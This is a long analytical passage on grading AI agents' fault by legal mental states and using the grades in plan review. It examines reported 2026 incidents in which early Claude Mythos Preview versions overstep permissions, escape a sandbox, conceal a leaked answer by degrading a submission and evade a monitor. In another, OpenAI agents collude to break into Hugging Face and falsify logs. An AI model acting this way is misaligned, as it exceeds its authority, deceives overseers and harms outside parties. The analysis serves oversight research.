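If people struggle to tell knowledge from recklessness, it is fair to ask whether the two really differ. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, scanned the brains of forty people while they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Each participant saw between one and five suitcases, one of which held the secret goods, and would carry one picked at random. Participants knew they would be carrying the goods when there was only one suitcase, but with five they knew only that there was a one in five chance.

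Half the participants learned how likely a search was before they saw the suitcases. For those in this group who agreed to carry a case, a statistical model used the scans to classify whether they were certain or faced the one in five risk, and it was right 71 per cent of the time, well above chance. Its accuracy depended strongly on how much the participants already knew when the suitcases appeared.

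The result is good evidence that being certain and taking a modest risk are different brain states, but it doesn't show that the law draws its line in the right place. The study compared 100 per cent with 20 per cent, so it doesn't establish a boundary near practical certainty. A scan might also distinguish a 20 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one, though both are reckless. A difference in the brain doesn't make one state more blameworthy than the other. The participants also knew the exact odds, and those odds concerned a fact about a suitcase rather than a harm that might follow.

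A court couldn't use the method, because nobody scans a defendant's brain during the crime. But a planner's developer can rerun the planner and record its internal states. It could train a probe on runs where the planner estimates the chance of a loss at either 100 or 20 per cent, then apply the probe to the run that went wrong. The same caution would apply, because a probe that separates those two cases might not distinguish 80 per cent from 99.

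### How people grade machines

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, suspected that people blame AI systems because they think the systems can have guilty states of mind. They gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The system's abilities varied between participants, who judged whether it knew of a substantial risk and how much it was to blame.

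People were willing to call the system reckless and to blame it. Those who thought it was more capable were more willing to say that it knew about the risk, and those who said so blamed it more. The results also suggested that people blame the human user somewhat less when the system is more sophisticated.

Letting a system's abilities affect its grade is partly reasonable, because a planner that usually spots bad backups probably spotted this one too. But the participants were responding to a description of the system, and an investigator may likewise respond to a planner's reputation. If a vendor advertises its planner as an expert, an investigator might call an oversight reckless and then blame the hospital manager who approved the plan less. Hiding the planner's name and marketing from the investigator would help, as would grading the manager separately.

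Kneer and Stuart asked about only one kind of knowledge, awareness of a substantial risk, so their experiment doesn't show whether people can tell a reckless machine from a knowing or purposeful one. Some participants may also have used "knew" loosely, as people do when they say that a thermostat knows the room is cold.

### Which grades could investigators use?

Merging knowledge and recklessness into one grade, perhaps called "aware of the risk", would remove much of the disagreement. On the 2011 figures, people would have graded 80 per cent of the knowing stories and 82 per cent of the reckless ones correctly. Two people reading the same reckless story would have agreed about 69 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent. Some of that gain would come from merging any two grades, because a shorter scale leaves fewer ways to be wrong. The people in the study also had five options, and they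 might have used the words differently with four. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* investigates whether what "knowingly" and "recklessly" mean to people depends on the alternatives.

Merging "knowing" and "reckless" would hide whether the planner expected the loss or only risked it, but the investigator can keep that information by recording the planner's own estimate, if she has it. "Aware of the risk, estimated at 8 per cent" is more useful than either label. Recording the estimate also avoids an argument about whether 90 per cent counts as practical certainty, which the Code leaves open, as Shen and colleagues point out.

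Negligence and recklessness should stay separate grades because they need different fixes, even though nearly a third of people in the 2011 study called John reckless when he was only negligent. Before asking investigators for a grade, it would be safer to ask them for facts, such as whether the planner's reasoning mentioned the risk and whether a warning changed its plan. Two people are more likely to agree on those facts than on whether the planner was reckless, and the facts mostly determine the grade.

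If purposeful incidents are rare, most of the incidents labelled purposeful may be mislabelled, even though purpose looks like the most dependable of the four faults. In 2011, people wrongly called John purposeful 9 per cent of the time when he was knowing, 5 per cent when he was reckless and 2 per cent when he was negligent. Suppose that only one incident in a hundred is purposeful and the other ninety-nine are spread evenly over the remaining grades, including blameless. Investigators with the same error rates would label about five incidents purposeful, and on average fewer than one of those labels would be correct. An investigator who suspects purpose should therefore run further tests before anyone acts on the label.

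All these numbers probably overstate how reliably real investigators would tell the grades apart, because the stories state what John was thinking, whereas a juror usually has to infer it from what a defendant did. A planner's reasoning text is sometimes as explicit as the stories, for instance when it gives a one in twenty chance that the backup is bad. When the text doesn't mention the risk, I expect much lower agreement.

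Investigators have some advantages over the public, because they can train, as the law professors had, and can discuss a case before deciding, which the participants in these experiments could not. But their backgrounds may still affect their grades. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Justin Levinson in which students in Beijing chose more culpable states of mind, on average, than American students who read the same stories. A company with safety teams in several countries could check for such differences by giving each team the same twenty logs, with the planner's name removed, and comparing the grades before the teams discuss them.

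## How would the grades sort the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the stories about John, participants could read what he was thinking, but the records of real incidents have gaps. Two sets of incidents from 2026 have unusually full records. Anthropic described misconduct by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and three outside researchers investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both sets, an agent's grade can differ between elements, and for some elements there isn't enough evidence to choose a grade.

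### Stopping everyone's evaluations

A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation. The model also stopped all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls this reckless, though it uses the word loosely.

The model stopped the researcher's own evaluation purposely and with permission, so its fault lies in stopping the others. Before running its command, a competent agent would probably have checked which jobs it would stop. The model therefore looks at least negligent, and the warnings make it hard to excuse the lapse as minor.

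Whether the model was also reckless depends on how the warnings affected its decision. It may have lost track of them by the time it chose a command, or it may have considered them but wrongly concluded that the command would stop only one job. It was reckless only if it realised that other people's jobs might stop and went ahead anyway. If it realised that they were practically certain to stop, it acted knowingly. Anthropic's description of the incident doesn't include the model's reasoning, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

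Anthropic could narrow down the possible grades by rerunning the request and having the server list, just before the model acts, the forty other jobs that the command will stop. If the model originally overlooked those jobs, or knew it might stop them but hoped it wouldn't, it should now switch to a narrower command. If it had accepted that they would stop, it would carry on.

### Posting internal work in public

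In another incident, an early version was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub, against the employee's wishes. Anthropic calls this reckless too, but recklessness is the hardest grade to infer from what happened.

The model posted the material deliberately. If it knew that the page was public and that the material was internal, it was practically certain that outsiders would be able to read it, so it exposed the material knowingly. If it never considered one of those facts, it was negligent at most. It was reckless only if it suspected that the page was public, or that the material was internal, and posted without finding out.

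Anthropic's monitoring provides some indirect evidence about the model's aim. In fewer than one in 500,000 responses, Mythos Preview, including the final version, put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open. It did so to show the information to employees, and Anthropic saw no malice in these cases. If the GitHub posting was similar, the exposure was a side effect, and an internal page would have served the model's aim just as well.

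In a different test, the model published information in a way that looks purposeful. A simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both. It then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic interprets the posts as an effort to demonstrate its success. If that is right, the model posted the details in order to make them public.

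### Hiding a leaked answer

The model that came across a forbidden answer while debugging was negligent at most when it exposed the answer, but its later conduct was worse. Anthropic gives two accounts of what appears to be this episode. In the summary, the model then tried to solve the question independently and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate, but in the detailed analysis, it submitted the leaked number and widened the uncertainty range around it.

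Only the detailed account clearly shows the model using the leaked answer. If the model really did solve the question again, it may have used the leak only to judge how accurate its answer could be without looking suspicious. In both accounts it concealed the leak on purpose, making its submission worse to avoid suspicion when it could have reported the leak and declined to answer.

Purpose is harder to establish when the model offers an innocent explanation. In one case, an early version of a model had instructions not to change anything, but it needed information it could get only by posting a comment. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment, with a message saying it was only a dry run. When the system refused the command, the model said it had been an accident. An investigator with only that explanation might grade the attempt as negligent, but the false message is evidence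 that the model knew posting was forbidden and meant to disguise it.

These cases are rare. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all involving early versions. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool, and none by the final version. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. A model can therefore conceal something on purpose without having started out hostile to its users.

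### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a secret piece of data. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't allow this, so the task is impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

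OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that others were doing the same. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They broke into the company's servers and read private data. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the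 rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

#### Why they wanted access

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
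| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive of about 60 per cent of the agents was to understand the scorer. Access to Hugging Face was therefore purposeful for nearly all of them, though they wanted it only as a means. Most had no clear idea how the attack would help, but hoped to find something interesting inside and share it on the board.

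The agents were interested in the scorer because, after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they mistakenly believed it would check how they had obtained the secret data. They had already worked out how to produce that data for any task, and OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. The mistake doesn't lower their grade, because they were still trying to get into Hugging Face. But it suggests a way to test whether they wanted anything from Hugging Face besides clues. If they didn't, agents that knew how the scoring worked should have had little reason to attack it.

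One agent's behaviour weakly supports this. It had assigned work to hundreds of other agents and hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own test. When the agents it sent found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation rose quickly from about 20 per cent once one agent had confirmed that it could read files on the servers. Comparing these agents with their peers would excuse almost all of them, so an engineer would need to use the careful human as a minimum standard.

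#### Whether they knew they lacked permission

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." These agents knew they had no authority to enter Hugging Face's servers. The honest-error explanation does not cover their conduct, because neither had misunderstood its instructions.

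It is less certain that all 700 agents knew they were exceeding their authority. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of its task, but that finding rests on only 10 to 30 transcripts. An investigator could reasonably conclude that agents often knew. To grade any one agent as knowing, she would need to read its own transcript rather than pool the knowledge of everyone on the board.

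An agent might also have believed that the board had given it permission. The agents developed rules for assigning work and vetoing plans, and one took comfort that the board hadn't prohibited the use of some credentials it had found. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they accepted such assignments. The investigators did not examine the effect of this training because it was outside their scope. If an agent sincerely took an assignment as authorisation, it did not know that it lacked authority, and it might be only negligent about that element. This would be a poor excuse, because a careful agent would realise that other agents taking the same test couldn't authorise it to enter another company's servers.

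#### What they thought about the harm

The attack could harm Hugging Face by exposing private data or disrupting its service. The agents were looking for private data and posted some of it to the board, so the loss of privacy was their chosen means of learning about the scorer. Like the torturer who needs his victim's pain, they would have considered the attack a failure if they had seen no private data.

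The agents don't seem to have wanted to disrupt the service. One obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete running machines at Hugging Face, but decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risk. As far as the investigators know, it kept to that decision, though it went on using credentials it had no right to use. This agent gained access purposely, but its awareness that it could damage the machines did not by itself make it reckless about that damage, because it took care to avoid it.

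Other agents set different limits on what they would do. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email, saying it would be social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person into giving something up, and the first agent obeyed. The investigators think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack.

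One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as malicious activity and refused to take part. Its refusal makes it harder to excuse the other agents in this setting as incapable of recognising the wrong and acting accordingly, but a single refusal is weak evidence of how easily they could have done so.

It is unclear whether most of the agents considered the risk of disruption. They could weigh risks when their own scores were at stake. One abandoned an experiment because it put the chance of spoiling its own task at more than 10 per cent and the likely benefit at less than 5. The excerpts that Wijk and colleagues published contain no similar estimate of the chance of damaging Hugging Face. Perhaps the agents never made one, in which case many were negligent about disruption. But the private version of the investigators' report had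 more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, with paraphrases of some others. The transcripts may therefore contain estimates that the published report leaves out.

No agent told a human about the attack. The investigators' search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting what others were doing. According to the AI system that analysed these cases, the agents mostly thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. Their failure to report is evidence of how little weight they gave to the people affected. It isn't willful blindness, because these agents had already seen the problem.

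#### Who they were trying to deceive

At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying something. All the successful cases the investigators found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents very rarely reasoned explicitly about deceiving humans, and then only weakly, although a few gave malicious changes innocent-sounding descriptions.

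An investigator should therefore grade the deception separately for each audience. The agents acted purposely toward the scorer. But a false record misleads anyone who later relies on it. An agent that understood this could be reckless or knowing toward those people without aiming to deceive them. The published evidence doesn't show how many agents understood this.

#### How reliable is the investigation?

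The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They report that these agents made errors and poor judgments, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no specific lies.

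This matters for grading because the analysts tended to be charitable. One described an agent submitting a malicious change under a harmless-sounding title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that even this description may have overstated the problem, because the agent had the board's approval and might have believed it had the owner's too. So two analysts with the same evidence could disagree about whether the agent intended to deceive anyone. The direct quotations about lacking permission are more dependable, because readers can interpret them for themselves.

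OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

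The most useful missing evidence would come from rerunning the agents with one thing changed, such as telling them how the scorer worked or giving them a way to report a breach. The investigators couldn't do this with the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Keeping a dangerous model out of use is sensible, but it leaves the agents' reasoning text as the main evidence of what they were aiming at.

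### What the developers knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models operated with reduced safeguards and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Neither description identifies a grade of fault, because an agent can take actions misaligned with its task whether or not it knows it.

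The agents' knowledge does not automatically count as OpenAI's either. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that the crime is knowingly hacking a website, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He thinks the law on hacking by AI systems is unclear.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. This points to negligence where OpenAI missed the signs, and to recklessness where it recognised them and did nothing.

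The events of early July fall between these. OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. It paused some evaluations while it dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access to an internal system, and it replaced that system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents set up the main message board the next day. By then someone at OpenAI knew that its agents would break into systems they weren't supposed to control. If the people who approved the restart honestly believed that the repairs had removed the danger, they did not consciously disregard it, though they may have been negligent to believe that. If they knew that a substantial risk remained and had no good reason to take it, they were reckless. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings don't show which is true.

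OpenAI's response may affect how a court or regulator would grade a similar incident in future. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now examines its agents' reasoning text, tools and actions more closely. If staff read that an agent is planning an intrusion and let it continue, they could be reckless, like the hospital reviewer who read about the backup.

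Anthropic describes its own state of mind more directly, writing that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first allowed its staff to use early versions of Mythos Preview. Its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar behaviour, which raised some concern, but it was unclear how that would carry over to real use. The company also held the model back for a 24-hour review, which it had not done with earlier models. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because it included too few long sessions. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has an interest in how others judge its fault. On its account, it knew of a risk but underestimated it, so whether it was reckless or at most negligent depends on whether the risk it recognised was already substantial and unjustifiable.

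### Where the two-way split goes wrong

Neither "honest" nor "adversarial" accurately describes the planner in the leaked-answer incident. The model could be called honest when it ran the search that exposed the answer, but not when it tried to hide it. Calling the model adversarial would account for the attempt to hide the answer, but would also suggest that it had been working against its users from the start, and Anthropic found no sign of that.

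The Hugging Face attack would probably count as adversarial, because many of the agents meet Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment. The label fits their willingness to break rules, and it would lead OpenAI to restrict what they could access. But it would also imply that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or hide from their human overseers, and there is little evidence of either. Applying it to every agent on the message board would also include the one that refused to join the attack.

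The stopped evaluations and the public GitHub page are more likely to be taken for honest mistakes. They may be just that, but the published evidence doesn't rule out that the model saw the danger and went ahead. If an investigator defaulted to ordinary error, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues' classifier did, nobody would have a reason to check the model's reasoning.

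## Do the grades serve a reviewer better than the two-way split?

An investigator grades a failure after it has happened, but a reviewer has to approve or reject a plan before anyone knows whether it will do harm. She may never learn what the planner foresaw. The grades help her only if they change what she checks, what she asks the planner or how she treats its next plan.

The grades help a reviewer decide where else to look, though they often don't change how she fixes the problem she has just found. If the hospital's plan has no backup check, she will add one whatever the reason for its absence. But if the planner overlooked the backup, it may have overlooked other things, such as whether the new server has enough space. If it knowingly risked going without the backup to meet the deadline, she should look at every other step that takes a long time to do properly. If it wanted the records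 gone, she should stop the move and recheck the plans she approved last month.

The two-way split gives her no such lead for the gambling planner, which was neither short of information nor attempting sabotage.

### One plan, several grades

The grades also let a reviewer treat parts of the same conduct differently. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital executives that draws on the Model Penal Code, describes a worker who takes blood from a patient early in the morning. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright lights annoy the patient, so she turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. There she mistakes a nurse's tube for one of her own and puts her patient's name on it. The patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion.

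Marx concludes that the worker broke the labelling rule knowingly but mislabelled the blood negligently. She wasn't reckless, because she saw no significant risk in labelling the tubes away from the bedside. Calling her "honest" would leave out the deliberate breach, and calling her "adversarial" would be absurd when she was trying to let a patient sleep. Grading the two faults separately also suggests a different fix for each. A supervisor could explain why the rule exists, and a printer at the bedside would make the mix-up less likely.

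A planner might skip a required approval on purpose without knowing that the backup is bad. The reviewer could respond to the skipped approval by restricting the planner's permissions, and to the bad backup by testing what the planner knows about backups, without treating the whole plan as sabotage.

### A remedy for each grade

| Grade | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Tests on tasks with known hazards, checklists, a more capable planner | The planner may see a hazard and accept it |
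| Recklessness or knowledge | A duty to list known risks, with estimates | The planner may miss a risk or hide it |
| Willful blindness | An order to run the check and report the result | The planner may avoid some other check |
| Purpose | Restricted access, independent monitoring, checks the planner can't predict | The planner may make an honest mistake within its permissions |

A remedy for one grade of fault can make another worse. Shah and colleagues list improving an AI system's capabilities among the main ways to reduce its mistakes. That should help a planner that overlooks bad backups. But if a planner has the goal of destroying the records, making it more capable may only help it hide what it is doing.

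Unlike a test, a duty to disclose moves the decision to accept a risk from the planner to the reviewer. In the earlier example, skipping a $12,000 check creates an 8 per cent chance of a $2,000,000 loss. The reckless planner knows this and accepts the risk on the hospital's behalf. If it has to state the risk in the plan, the reviewer can refuse it. She applies her own priorities, so she doesn't have to correct the planner's first.

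The reviewer does need the planner to answer truthfully. Models admit more when someone asks them directly, as Anthropic's tests with leaked answers showed, and developers can also train them to admit errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes one method, using 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, a user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. It is sensible to include the correct answers, because a model trained only on errors might learn to confess to everything.

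However, admitting a wrong answer about chemistry is much easier than disclosing a risk in a plan with several thousand steps. The user in the training data also asks about one particular answer, but a reviewer often can't name the risk she is worried about. She has to ask for a list of risks, and she can't easily tell whether it is complete.

Anthropic has trained for disclosure in conditions closer to real work. After early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions and exceeded their permissions, the company added training tasks that penalise such behaviour. Some of these tasks begin after the model has already misbehaved, so that it learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse. They don't reward finishing the job, because such a reward might encourage the model to misbehave more covertly. Similarly, a planner that loses reward whenever a reviewer rejects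 a plan because of a risk it listed would learn to list fewer risks.

Anthropic also chooses different remedies for different problems, but it sorts the problems by cause. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, Anthropic may add training examples. If a model exploits a scoring error in a training task, Anthropic repairs the task. A developer who knows the cause of a failure may not need a grade. But a hospital's reviewer rarely knows the cause, and she can at least use a grade to decide which kind of remedy to ask the vendor for.

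### Reviewing a thousand plans

An invented example shows how much the choice of remedy can matter. Of 1,000 plans, 30 have a flaw the planner overlooked, 8 have one it recklessly accepted, and 2 have one it put there on purpose. Standard review catches 80 per cent of the negligent flaws, 50 per cent of the reckless ones and 5 per cent of the purposeful ones. A stronger review, designed to catch a planner that is working against the reviewer, catches 85, 80 and 60 per cent respectively.

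A third option is to keep standard review and also ask the planner to list the risks it knows about. The list exposes 6 of the 8 reckless plans, and standard review catches one of the remaining two. The table gives the average number of flawed plans that get through.

| Grade | Flawed plans | Standard review | Standard review with the question | Stronger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 30 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
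| Recklessness | 8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Purpose | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 40 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

The question alone removes three of the five extra flawed plans that standard review lets through. It works better than the stronger review against reckless flaws but does not reduce purposeful ones.

The comparison changes if a purposeful flaw does more harm than the others. Suppose it does 100 times as much, because the planner chose the most damaging place for it. If an ordinary flaw counts as one unit of harm, standard review with the question lets through 6 + 1 + 190 = 197 units, and the stronger review lets through 4.5 + 1.6 + 80 = 86.1. In both cases, almost all the harm comes from purposeful flaws, which occur in two plans in a thousand.

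Whether the stronger review is worth buying also depends on its price. Suppose an ordinary missed flaw costs $10,000, and the stronger review costs $100 more per plan than standard review with the question, or $100,000 more in total. If all flaws do equal harm, the stronger review stops two more of them and saves $20,000, which is less than it costs. If a purposeful flaw does 100 times the harm of an ordinary one, it saves about $1.1 million. It breaks even when a purposeful flaw does a little over eight times the harm.

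### What if she can't rule out purpose?

A critic of the grades could reply that the reviewer doesn't know how many of the flaws are purposeful, so she has to prepare for an opponent anyway. The example supports this reply. If prices stay the same and a purposeful flaw is 100 times as harmful, the stronger review is worth buying when purposeful flaws occur in more than about one plan in 6,000. No grading method comes close to establishing that they are rarer than that. Even if the reviewer could recognise every purposeful flaw she saw, she would have to examine about 18,000 plans and find none to be 95 per cent confident of it.

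But she doesn't have to prepare for an opponent everywhere. A planner that aims to do enormous damage can do it only through a plan that makes such damage possible. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 plans could do such damage, for instance by wiping a server, that both purposeful plans are among them, and that the other flaws are spread evenly. If she gives those 100 plans the stronger review and the other 900 the standard one, and asks about known risks in every case, about 87 units of harm get through. That is almost the same amount as if every plan got the stronger review, with a tenth of the extra reviewing.

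The reviewer uses the stakes to decide where to prepare for a purposeful planner, and the grades help her with the other 900 plans. Asking about known risks in those plans lets her stop almost three reckless ones that standard review would have missed. A reviewer who thought only in terms of honest and adversarial planners would have had little reason to ask about known risks.

### Flaws that nobody meant to hide

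A more fundamental objection is that "adversarial" can describe a plan's errors without describing the planner. It may matter most to a reviewer that the errors fall where her checks fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval can cause this without any planner being aware of it. Repeated drafting can also cause it.

Suppose a planning task is so hard that only one draft in a hundred is sound. A reviewer passes every sound draft and a fifth of the flawed ones. If she sees one draft for each of 100 such tasks, she approves about 21, and 20 of those are flawed. She also rejects 79 drafts, so she can tell that the tasks are too hard for the planner. Now suppose a program replaces each rejected draft with a new one until she approves one. All 100 tasks end with an approved plan, and about 95 of the plans are flawed. The planner never tried to deceive her. Under the grades,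 it would be negligent at most.

A test of Anthropic's system for monitoring training shows how such errors could arise. The system often failed to detect a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that an automated grader accepted it. A model could learn to do this without realising that its answers are wrong, because the grader rewards confidence either way.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating that the monitor had reliably detected, to make them harder for it to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to count it as a severe issue. After up to ten rounds, in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of the kinds tested fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically adversarial, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The model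 was deliberately evading the monitor in these tests, but repeated drafting and rejection could find some of the same weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

This objection shows that a grade is not always enough to choose the remedy. The usual remedy for negligence is more testing, but revising plans until they pass the same test would make this problem worse. The reviewer needs a check whose results never reach the planner. Anthropic keeps its main monitoring and audits out of training for this reason. When they reveal a problem, it builds a separate, simpler test to try out fixes and takes the training data for the fix from a third source. Similarly, a hospital could have one reviewer comment on drafts and another make the final decision. It should also record how many drafts came before the approved one, since approval of a first draft is better evidence than approval of a fiftieth.

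The two-way split also handles these cases poorly unless someone stretches it. Shah and colleagues' broad definition of misalignment covers even a system that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. This groups some unintended failures with deliberate ones, which may be right if they need the same defences, but it also erases the difference between a planner that would disclose a flaw if asked and one that has nothing to disclose. It would be better to record what the planner foresaw separately from how its plan got through review.

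### Blame and prediction

Lawyers developed the grades to decide how much punishment someone deserves for a past act, but a reviewer wants to know what a planner will do next. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, for example, estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite the company's defences. The report describes the model as apparently the best-aligned that Anthropic had released. It still puts the overall risk, though very low, higher than for earlier models, because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision. Ranking the models by how blameworthy their conduct was could therefore have ranked them wrongly by risk.

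Ayres and Balkin would judge AI by objective standards. They liken a chatbot that makes false statements about someone to a defectively designed product, not to a reckless journalist. But a manufacturer that is liable for every defective product still has to find the defect, and a planner's defect may be a bad estimate, a bad trade-off or a bad goal.

The grades can help a reviewer if we use them to predict what a planner will do rather than to assign blame. A reviewer who calls a planner negligent predicts that a warning about the risk will change its plan, while one who calls it reckless predicts that the same warning won't. The prediction no longer applies once the developer updates the model, which may happen every few months, whereas a person's record usually stays relevant for longer.

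The order of the grades is a poor guide to which planner is more dangerous. A planner that alters a log to hide a $500 mistake acts purposely. A planner that accepts an 8 per cent chance of losing $2,000,000 is only reckless, but its expected loss is $160,000. In the thousand plans, standard review lets through 4 reckless flaws and 1.9 purposeful ones, so the purposeful flaws do more harm in total only if each is, on average, more than about twice as harmful as a reckless one. A reviewer should set her priorities by multiplying how often a flaw occurs, how often she misses it and how much harm it does. The grade can help her estimate each of these.

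### When the grade changes the decision

The grade hardly matters if a single plan could do irreparable damage and the stronger review is practical. It also hardly matters if a simple rule would fix the problem for every planner, such as a lock that prevents anyone from wiping a server until the backup passes a test.

Distinguishing negligent flaws from reckless ones matters more when a planner will write many more plans and the hospital can afford only one improvement. Suppose the hospital can either pay for tests that halve the number of negligent flaws or introduce the question about known risks. With 30 negligent and 8 reckless flaws, each option would reduce the number of flawed plans that pass standard review by three, so the hospital should choose the cheaper one.

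If the numbers were reversed, with 8 negligent flaws and 30 reckless ones, the tests would stop fewer than one extra flawed plan. The question would stop about eleven, assuming it still exposed three-quarters of the reckless plans, so the hospital should choose the question. A two-way record that counted every flaw short of sabotage as honest would show 38 honest flaws and 2 adversarial ones in both cases, giving the hospital no reason to change its decision.

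This advantage depends on being able to tell negligence from recklessness fairly often, which is feasible when the planner's reasoning text mentions the risk and much harder when it doesn't. The hospital can tolerate some misgraded plans, though, because it needs only a rough idea of which kind of flaw is more common, and it could get that by studying a sample.

### The scale that hospitals and airlines use

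Aviation and medicine already respond differently to different kinds of fault, under a scheme called just culture. Marx's 2001 guide describes four overlapping kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violations. Recent versions usually have three categories. According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, managers redesign the system after human error, coach people after at-risk behaviour and may discipline them for reckless behaviour.

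At-risk behaviour means leaving out an expected safeguard, often because the person underestimates the risk or has come to see it as normal. The worker who labelled the blood tubes away from the bedside is an example. In the Code's terms, such a person may break a rule knowingly and still be only negligent about the harm. The category is useful because this combination is common. Marx reports that at one American airline, over half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy. Most had become normal practice, and the staff didn't realise how much the breaches added to the risk. A planner could develop a similar habit if it skipped backup tests a thousand times in training and nothing went wrong.

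Just culture also tries to stop managers from judging conduct by its result. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job, so one fatal error was enough, even if another nurse's identical mistake had harmed no one. A company that investigates its planner only after a loss has the same problem, because gambling on the backup usually causes no loss.

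#### Can people apply it?

People disagree about how to apply even a three-category scale, which should be easier to use than the Code's. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated films of incidents to 449 people in Spain, including doctors, nurses, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. Each person classified what the characters did as honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was 67 per cent for reckless behaviour, 48 for honest error and 46 for at-risk behaviour.

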